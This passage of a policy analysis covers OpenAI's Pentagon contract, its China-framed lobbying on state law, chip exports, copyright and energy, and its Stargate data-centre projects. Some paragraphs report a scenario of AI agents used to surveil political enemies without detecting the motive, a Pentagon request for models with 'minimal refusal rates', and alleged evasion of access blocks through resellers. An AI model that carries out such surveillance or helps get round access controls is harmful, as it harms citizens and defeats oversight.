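OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raises the question of how the principle on government power applies within the United States. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for military AI prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Early in 2026 the department sought to put the companies' models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Courts have since split on the designation. Altman announced OpenAI's deal on 27 February.

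The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The published contract language is looser. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing surveillance law.

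After a backlash, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to the deal, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the department's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. According to OpenAI's page, work for those agencies would need a new agreement, but Altman's version, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), would require only "a follow-on modification" to the existing one.

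Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised objections to the contract in a personal capacity. His *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that the laws the contract cites have allowed mass surveillance before. Under one of them, the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. He also questions the contract's use of the words "intentionally" and "deliberately", because the government usually describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one in a hundred of them were American, it obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, which on this reading would not be intentional. The government has also long held that "surveillance" means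 collecting data, so searching data it already has does not count. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called such terms "weasel words".

Other critics asked for the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that only releasing it would settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary, doubted that the contract contained the NSA exclusion, though a political committee he co-founded gets some of its money from Anthropic. OpenAI's head of national security wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. Senator Ron Wyden replied that the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' data for years.

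OpenAI responds that the contract is one of several safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, which the company says rules out fully autonomous weapons because those need a model on the device. OpenAI runs its own safety filters and can update them, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. It says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes in the law cannot loosen them. It also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

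An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), argued that these safeguards matter more than the wording, and that filters need not be perfect to catch mass surveillance. The claim about filters is plausible for crude bulk searches. But the same post describes how the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI could investigate their political enemies on a large scale, while each agent might be unable to tell that its orders were political. A filter that checks one request at a time would have the same difficulty detecting the political motive.

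Contract papers released in September include a version in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. It also told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the full text is secret.

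Even as OpenAI describes it, the agreement covers only part of the company's principle. The surveillance limits protect only Americans. The 2025 contracts were meant to "improve military advantage", which is hard to separate from the ability to threaten other states. OpenAI presumably objects to aggression and not to deterrence, but it has not written that distinction into the principle.

The argument over the deal was partly about whether "democratic" describes who makes the rules for AI or how AI is used. Altman told his staff "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. This is sound as a view about who should make the rules, because the Pentagon answers to an elected president and Congress, and OpenAI does not answer to voters or legislators in the same way. But it is risky as a view about use,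 since elected governments can also amass power over their citizens. EFF argued that the public should not have to rely on a few executives or Pentagon officials to protect its liberties.

OpenAI has since accepted much of this. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, it wrote that putting powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power, and that the company itself "is not elected". In August it announced *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative to give oversight bodies the tools and training to scrutinise how governments use AI. This is the most convincing version of democratic AI that the company has offered, because it combines limits on use with institutions that can enforce them. But it works only if those institutions can see what they are overseeing. The government blacked out all of the section headed "System Oversight"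 in the February amendments to OpenAI's contract before releasing the papers.

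## What did OpenAI ask Washington to do in the name of competing with China?

OpenAI made its fullest list of requests in a submission that Lehane sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 13 March 2025. In January President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan to keep the United States dominant in AI, and the office had invited public comments. Lehane asked for protection from state AI laws, new rules on exporting chips, a secure right to train on copyrighted work, help with building data centres and power lines, and faster government purchases of AI. OpenAI added to most of these requests over the following year.

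He tied all of them to China, writing that the United States was ahead but that its lead was "not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. The model worked through problems step by step before answering. He considered it at best on a par with several American models, but thought it mattered because it showed how close China had come.

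Lehane credited China with four advantages. As an authoritarian state, it could quickly gather energy, data, engineers and money. It could press its AI on countries that wanted its infrastructure loans. Its developers would also gain if American states regulated AI and if democracies enforced copyright strictly, because Chinese developers were unlikely to obey either set of rules. The last two advantages explain why a paper about China discusses American domestic law at length.

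Besides warning about data access and hidden manipulation, Lehane alleged that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property. He attributed this to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American property rights. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had put less work into safety training.

### Protection from state laws

Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, as a single "front door" to all the agencies concerned with security and competitiveness. Companies could test their models on secure federal premises and tell officials what they had learned about risks. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from some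 liability. That protection would include preemption, with federal law overriding state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress.

The bargain favours the companies. State laws bind them, but Lehane described the federal scheme as "purely voluntary", and he did not say that companies would have to pass a test, or act on a bad result, to keep their protection. His example of a harmful state measure was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The state bills that Lehane counted covered AI of every kind, including deepfakes and hiring software, and few of them dealt with frontier model security.

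OpenAI would have reason to make this request even without competition from China, because a company that sells nationwide prefers one set of rules to fifty. In its January Economic Blueprint, OpenAI had made the case largely through the history of cars, recalling that Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 made someone walk ahead of each car with a flag, while the United States built national roads and came to dominate the industry. Competition with China gave OpenAI the further argument that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. That is true, but it matters for the race only if compliance would slow American developers substantially, and Lehane gave no estimate of the delay.

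Altman took a similar line before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), predicted AGI during Trump's term and called for "concrete steps" to ensure that an American-led AI built on democratic values prevailed over an authoritarian one. According to Tech Policy Press, Altman said at the hearing that it would be "disastrous" to make developers have their systems vetted before release. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", although two years earlier he had asked senators for licences and safety tests before release.

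Senator Maria Cantwell also asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and the president of Microsoft, said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three also wanted to beat China, so the goal alone does not settle how much regulation to have.

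In an August post about its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the space race if state rules had held back work on transistors, and said that Chinese companies would benefit from a patchwork of state laws. It suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both. The European option is awkward for the March argument, in which Lehane complained about state laws modelled on European ones. If OpenAI could follow the European code and stay ahead of China, it could presumably do the same under a similar California code. Its better argument is that complying with several similar sets of rules wastes effort.

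### Three tiers of countries

On exports, OpenAI asked for changes to the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. Earlier controls had mainly kept advanced American chips from China and a few other countries, but the new rule sorted the whole world into three tiers of access. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but change how countries were assigned to them.

| Tier | The rule of January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal |
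|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close allies, with few limits | US allies, and countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose little risk of passing chips on |
| II | Most of the world, with a cap on computing power for each country | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other US technology reach Tier III |
| III | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, with exports largely barred | China, countries aligned with it and others under a US arms embargo, with exports still barred |

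The January rule put India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland in Tier II, where the standard cap allowed each country roughly 50,000 of the best chips through 2027. OpenAI's version would have moved most Tier II countries to Tier I and abolished the caps.

Lehane explained the change in marketing terms. A company's total addressable market is everyone who could conceivably buy its product, which for American AI he defined as "the entire world less the PRC [People's Republic of China] and its few allies". The serviceable market is the part it can realistically win, in this case the countries that would rather build on "democratic rails", meaning American chips, data centres and models. He wanted Washington to get as many of those countries as possible to commit. The United States could lose its lead in adoption even while it had the best models.

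Companies from Tier I countries would still have had to control the data centres, protect model weights from theft and stay away from the military and intelligence services of Tier III. The conditions could also have included the ban on risky Chinese models and on equipment such as Huawei's Ascend chips. Separately, Lehane asked American diplomats to "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure". A friendly government would therefore have gained access to American chips but had less freedom to buy Chinese ones.

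A buyer in a Tier II country could still import advanced chips if it met the Tier I security rules and accepted further checks, which might include hardware features that, for example, report a chip's location. Countries would also have a published route to Tier I. For Tier III, Lehane suggested extending the controls to chips used for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Developers were using both to make models better at reasoning, so limits aimed at the older kind of training did not cover everything that mattered.

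A country that had never let chips be diverted but declined to commit to democratic principles would fit none of the three tiers. On the most natural reading, US allies would enter Tier I whether or not they made that commitment. So the scheme rewarded alignment with Washington at least as much as democratic use of AI.

The strict treatment of Tier III and the bans on Chinese products depend entirely on the case for competing with China. Lifting the caps doesn't, because American companies would want more customers anyway. Lifting them also makes the restrictions on Tier III harder to enforce, since a cap limits how many chips can be smuggled through any one country. Without caps, the scheme depends on inspectors and security rules to stop smuggling. Lehane could reply that a capped country might buy from Huawei instead. The strength of that reply depends on how many chips Huawei can spare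 for export, and he gave no figure.

In December OpenAI put the choice more starkly, in comments to the Commerce Department on a planned programme of AI exports. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025) quotes Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI's head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, as writing that the world was "converging onto two AI stacks", meaning full sets of layers from chips to applications. He called the Chinese stack "state-directed, closed, and surveillance-heavy", and said every country would end up on one or the other. But in March OpenAI had warned about DeepSeek partly because its models were freely available. Anyone can run such models on American chips, so many countries may well mix the two stacks.

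Schwartz recommended American-led consortia that would give foreign partners a stake in the American stack and American companies a stake in foreign "national champions". Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also supported the programme.

### Copyright

American fair use doctrine allows people to use copyrighted work without permission for certain purposes. Publishers and writers were suing OpenAI for training on their work, and OpenAI claimed fair use in its defence. Lehane argued that OpenAI's models extract patterns from texts and do not reproduce them for readers, so training creates something new without destroying the market for the originals.

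He asked the government to protect this position by stopping "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, monitoring domestic lawsuits and weighing in where it saw important principles at risk, and releasing more government data. He criticised the European Union for letting rights holders opt out of having their work used in training, and warned that Britain was considering something similar.

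Lehane claimed that America would lose the race without fair use. He was right that American law would not stop Chinese developers from using the data, but his conclusion follows only if American developers could not afford to pay for what they used. OpenAI was already paying publishers such as News Corp and the Associated Press for licences. Without the fair use defence, American developers would have needed more such deals and would probably have had less data, but Lehane did not address how far that would have set back their models.

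Courts decide whether a use is fair by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work someone took, and the effect on the work's market. The legal case for fair use therefore doesn't depend on competition with China, which is only a reason for the government to take OpenAI's side.

### Money, power and raw materials

The Economic Blueprint argued that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and that if the United States did not attract those funds, "they will flow to China-backed projects". By March Lehane was writing of "hundreds of billions". Neither document explains why the money had to go to either American or China-backed projects. An investor could fund a data centre in France, or not invest in AI at all. American export controls also made Chinese AI projects riskier investments, because they might not get the chips they needed.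 The claim is more plausible for governments that want AI infrastructure soon and would take it from whichever country offered it.

To attract the money, Lehane backed a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits and loans, and government guarantees and advance purchases of computing power. He also asked for:

- A National Transmission Highway Act, modelled on the 1956 law behind the interstate roads, to speed up power lines, fibre and gas pipelines. Power lines could take ten years or more.
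- AI Economic Zones, where local, state and federal governments would approve power plants and data centres faster. Washington might waive environmental reviews there on national security grounds.
- Use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move orders to the front of the queue, for turbines and transformers.
- A "Compact for AI" among allies to pool capital and supply chains, in competition with China's infrastructure alliances.

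In June OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in the previous year. The paper proposed an American AI Leadership Reserve, which would secure computing power through long-term contracts and so reassure investors in data centres and power plants. Another proposal, which has no obvious connection with China, was for trusts that would pay communities around data centres a share of the profits, as Alaska does with oil revenue.

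OpenAI then made electricity the main measure of the race. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), from September, put China's new generating capacity in 2024 at 429 gigawatts (GW), about a third of total US capacity. One gigawatt can power a small city. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, Lehane (2025) compared this with the 51 GW the United States had added and called the difference the "electron gap". He asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about double the US figure for 2024.

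The comparison shows how fast China can build power capacity, but it shows much less about AI, because that capacity also serves factories, homes and electric cars, and AI developers need chips as well as electricity. The letter also uses a confusing percentage. In a passage about global growth, it gives the 51 GW added by the United States as 12%. If that meant 12% of the world's new capacity, the total would be 425 GW, less than the 429 GW China added alone. The 51 GW is, however, about 12% of China's total. The gap between the two countries is very large under either reading.

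The October letter asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and other materials. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that she was concerned it was laying the groundwork for government guarantees. Altman had publicly denied in November that OpenAI wanted guarantees for its data centres. The loan guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers, but the tax credit would have directly cut the cost of data centres.

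OpenAI's own figures would justify most of its infrastructure requests even without competition from China. Lehane cited an internal analysis that estimated the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure would add more than 5% to economic growth over three years. If correct, that would be reason enough to build the power lines. Competition with China matters more to the case for national security waivers, because those would set aside environmental reviews that voters might otherwise want to keep.

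### The government as a customer

Lehane called the use of AI in federal agencies "unacceptably low". He blamed FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud software is secure enough for the government. Its reviews took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial reviews. He wanted a faster route for suppliers that met set criteria, possibly including having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. That criterion would favour OpenAI over small companies that build on someone else's model. He also asked for quicker security clearances for frontier laboratories and government money to train custom models on classified data.

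By October the requests included a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres that private investors would help to pay for. On 26 May 2026 Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips, data centres, energy and technicians for running frontier models in government. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer. He cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a precedent, as OpenAI had done for the computing reserve in June 2025 and the materials reserve in October. The comparison is loose because chips go out of date within a few years, while stored oil stays useful for decades. Lehane recognised this by asking for "refreshable" computing power.

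The 2026 letter does not name China. It says that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted" and refers to adversaries, criminals and cyberattacks. So OpenAI could make this request without appealing to the contest with China that was central to its March submission. Slow purchasing wastes money whoever is ahead, and the government would need good cyberdefence against criminals even if China had no AI industry. The case for custom military models does depend on there being a capable adversary, though not necessarily China.

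### The accusation of copying

OpenAI made a more specific complaint about DeepSeek in a memo it sent to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the committee that April, cites the memo as a letter on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It concerned distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Distillation takes much less computing power than working out how to produce such answers from scratch, so it can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

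According to a Bloomberg report on the memo carried by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected new, disguised methods. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, reports that OpenAI alleged DeepSeek employees had got round its ban on Chinese users through unauthorised resellers and third-party routers, which pass on requests and hide their origin. OpenAI and Microsoft had first made the general allegation soon after R1 appeared, though the March 2025 submission left it out.

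This complaint is in tension with OpenAI's position on copyright, because OpenAI wants to learn from other people's writing without permission but objects to a competitor learning from its own models' writing. The cases do differ. If the complaint is accurate, DeepSeek broke terms of service and evaded a block, whereas much of what OpenAI trained on was openly readable. An author whose books OpenAI used might still consider that difference small.

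Other American developers made similar accusations, and the government took them up. Defense One (2026) reports that in April the White House science office accused China and other countries of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The affected models included Claude, Gemini and Grok as well as GPT, so OpenAI's memo may have played only a small part in the agencies' decision to name the companies.

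### What became policy

The diffusion rule never took full effect. At the hearing on 8 May 2025, the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said Trump had confirmed he would rescind it, and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it would do so. Rescinding the rule removed the caps on computing power, as OpenAI wanted, but also the tiers it had wanted to keep. Cruz had opposed the rule for months and Nvidia had publicly attacked it from the start, so the decision to rescind it is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

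Policy on China itself moved away from what OpenAI had asked for. Strict controls on advanced chips were the core of Tier III and the part of OpenAI's submission that depended most on the premise of competition with China. The government restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025, but relented in July. In January 2026 it formally allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Matt Pottinger, an Asia adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

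The Commerce Department tightened chip controls again on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule is closer to OpenAI's request, but *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. OpenAI's submission, made twenty months earlier, was therefore not the immediate cause.

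The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 overlapped with many of OpenAI's proposals. It called for exporting the full American AI stack to allies, speeding up environmental approval of data centres, and testing Chinese models for censorship and Party talking points. It also called for agencies to consider a state's AI laws before sending it AI funding. In the October letter, Lehane welcomed the plan's view that the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. The overlap doesn't prove that OpenAI influenced the plan, because the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, many from companies with similar wishes, and the president already favoured building more and regulating less.

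The dates also suggest that OpenAI's influence does not fully explain the government's actions. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), much as Lehane had suggested in March. It announced no preemption of state laws, because only Congress could grant that. The government announced a faster version of FedRAMP on 24 March, 11 days after his submission, so it must have been planning it already.

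The exports programme began with an executive order on the same day as the Action Plan. Its purpose was to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" and reduce other countries' dependence on rival technology, as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025). In October the International Trade Administration (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, asked for comments on how industry-led consortia should offer full packages of American AI. OpenAI recommended consortia in December, after the government had settled on them.

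By November 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen 33 consortia to get priority in export reviews and had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", short for "Super Intelligence" (Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That would help exporters but do little to win over countries that might otherwise choose Chinese AI.

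Preemption was harder to get. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In September Newsom signed SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot override state law, so OpenAI's main request still required an act of Congress.

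Congress considered several versions of preemption in 2026. A bipartisan House draft in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would put a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those terms are much tougher on AI companies than the voluntary arrangement OpenAI had proposed in March 2025. As the Senate began its last week before the November elections, News From The States judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a weak one on electricity costs (2026, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*).

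## How do Stargate and OpenAI for Countries put the idea into practice?

In January 2025, while it was lobbying Washington, OpenAI launched Stargate, a programme to build giant data centres in the United States. In May it offered to help other governments build their own. These projects test the idea of democratic AI in a way that policy papers can't, because OpenAI has to choose partners, sign contracts and decide what it will refuse.

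### Stargate at home

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison, the chairman of the cloud company Oracle, joined him. The partners intended to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, including $100 billion straight away. OpenAI said the project would "secure American leadership in AI".

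Stargate's money is private or foreign, although Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI for Countries Offers ‘A Clear Alternative to Authoritarian Versions of AI’*, mistakenly called it a federal project. The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A project to keep America ahead therefore relied partly on Emirati money from the start.

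The partners did not have $500 billion in hand. At most sites, a developer puts up the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank buys the chips, and OpenAI pays for the computing power over several years. The companies that build and equip the sites can borrow against those payments. In July 2025, OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity with Oracle. Fortune's *OpenAI Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) put the deal at more than $300 billion over five years. Including the sites OpenAI added that September, Fortune reported nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. The arrangement lets OpenAI use far more computing power than it could afford to buy, as long as its revenue grows fast enough to cover the payments.

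By April 2026 Stargate had seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity, close to New York City's peak demand, according to *OpenAI Stargate* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Only the first, in Abilene, Texas, was running. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW) of power for computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were working by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling and other equipment. In late November Epoch AI ranked Abilene third among the world's known AI data centres by power and second by computing capacity, behind Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

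Nearly halfway through the four years, Stargate had roughly an eighth of its planned American capacity running, at a campus that Epoch thinks cost $31 billion. But a site of this size takes two years or more to build, and Epoch expected most of the others to finish in late 2028. In April it judged that there was still enough time to complete the whole project by 2029.

The other sites were at very different stages. Epoch AI found nothing online in July at the campus in Shackelford County, near Abilene, and expected its first building to start operating in August 2027 (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*). Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that Texas approved a gas plant of almost 2.6 GW for that campus on 19 November and that construction was well underway. Epoch AI expects another Texas site to be finished at the end of 2028 (*OpenAI Stargate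 Milam*) and the New Mexico campus at around the same time (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*).

OpenAI has changed its plans. It dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company in August 2026. That campus would be larger than the seven April sites combined. It is hard to say when OpenAI will have met the $500 billion target, because it has changed what it means by Stargate. In January 2025 OpenAI presented Stargate as a new company, but by May it was using the name for its own "AI infrastructure platform".

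Some people who live near the sites oppose them. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local board voted against the campus, the developer sued, the township settled and construction began. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing permits for all data centres until the state had new safeguards. If "democratic" describes who makes the rules, these votes and campaigns are as much a part of democratic AI as OpenAI's policy papers, even though they slow the construction that OpenAI says democratic AI needs.

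### What governments get and what they give

OpenAI for Countries, announced on 7 May 2025, extends Stargate abroad. OpenAI wrote that many governments had asked for Stargates of their own, and set a first goal of ten projects with countries or regions.

A partner government gets help building data centres in its own country, so that sensitive data can stay there. Its citizens get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services. OpenAI also promised to keep improving the security of its models and the buildings that house them, and to set up a fund with the partner for local start-ups, using money from both.

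In return, the partner country helps to pay for the local project and invests in the wider Stargate network. OpenAI said the second investment would support "continued US-led AI leadership". This fits the argument of Altman's 2024 op-ed, in which the United States shares its technology with a coalition that helps it keep its lead.

The US government's formal power comes mainly from export controls. Where the rules require a licence for advanced chips, the Commerce Department can refuse it, attach conditions or approve fewer chips than the buyer wants. OpenAI said it would work on every partnership "in coordination with the US government", but it didn't describe any separate government approval of the contracts or of how a partner uses the models.

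Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short paper on security with three guiding principles:

1. "Extend and maintain our technology leadership."
2. Bring many countries together behind "U.S.-built democratic AI".
3. Keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

"Our" in the first principle could refer to OpenAI or to the United States. OpenAI probably meant a US lead, since the sentence after the list mentions both together and the other two principles are about America. The difference matters if another American company is ahead, because extending OpenAI's leadership and extending America's are then separate aims.

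None of the three principles concerns how a partner government treats its people. Any coalition of countries that bought American AI and left the best data centres in the United States would satisfy them. The same paper says that infrastructure should reflect democratic values, but its practical measures are meant to protect the technology. OpenAI must approve every person with access to its models. It also assesses risks before deploying each new model, and warns that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. A partner might therefore build a data centre and still not get OpenAI's best model.

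### The partnerships so far

The partnerships vary a great deal in size, and several have not gone as planned.

| Country | Announced | Planned capacity | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Under construction in late November 2026 |
| Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW | Microsoft reportedly took over capacity meant for OpenAI in April 2026 |
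| United Kingdom | September 2025 | 8,000 GPUs, perhaps 31,000 later | OpenAI reportedly paused the project in April 2026 |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Up to 500 MW | Letter of intent, October 2025 |
| India | February 2026 | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | Agreement with the Tata group, February 2026 |

Some agreements involve no data centre at all. The one with Greece, from September 2025, brings ChatGPT into secondary schools.

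The British project shows how tentative these announcements can be. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 GPUs from the British firm Nscale in early 2026. That is less than a fifth of the about 50,000 chips in a single building at Abilene. OpenAI mentioned no British investment in American data centres, which suggests that the terms of May 2025 were negotiable. It reportedly blamed energy costs and regulation for the project's later pause.

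Neither Britain nor Norway was likely to choose Chinese AI infrastructure. Britain had ordered Huawei equipment out of its 5G networks in 2020. Customer demand and Norway's cheap hydroelectric power therefore explain far more about why OpenAI went to these countries than competition with China does. China matters most in the first and largest case.

### The Emirati deal

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced a week later that it would use the first gigawatt. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company called this the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, thanked Trump for making it possible, and described the programme as rooted in "democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships".

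The cluster will be the UAE's largest AI data centre. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*. G42 probably owns the chips as well, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

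The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. The White House said the country would fund or build data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If it does, the deal will serve OpenAI's first and third principles well.

#### The chips and where they might leak

The two governments reached a preliminary understanding in May 2025 that reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The actual licences were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. At Abilene, 50,000 of the slightly older GB200 chips need 103 MW, so 35,000 GB300s would fill well under half of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The UAE needs several more approvals of that size to fill the gigawatt,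 and Washington can ask for something each time.

American critics of China worried that the technology might leak. It could do so in three main ways: someone could ship the chips on to China, a Chinese company could rent computing time on them remotely, or a spy could copy the weights of OpenAI's models. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE committed to strict measures against diversion. The two governments would also strengthen checks on customers, and reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers.

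Physical smuggling is probably the easiest of the three to prevent, because modern AI servers come in racks that weigh more than a tonne and an inspector can count them. Remote use is harder to spot, because a customer can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller. OpenAI says DeepSeek did something similar to get access to its models. Preventing theft of the weights depends mostly on OpenAI's own controls, including staff checks and encryption. The Commerce Department's announcement gave no schedule of inspections and no penalty for a breach, although the licences may contain both.

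Leo Schwartz (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* that some China hawks had objected to the Gulf projects on national security grounds. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called the Emirati investment "hugely beneficial for the United States". Both can be right, because the money is certain to help American companies and a leak might still do great harm.

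#### War reaches the site

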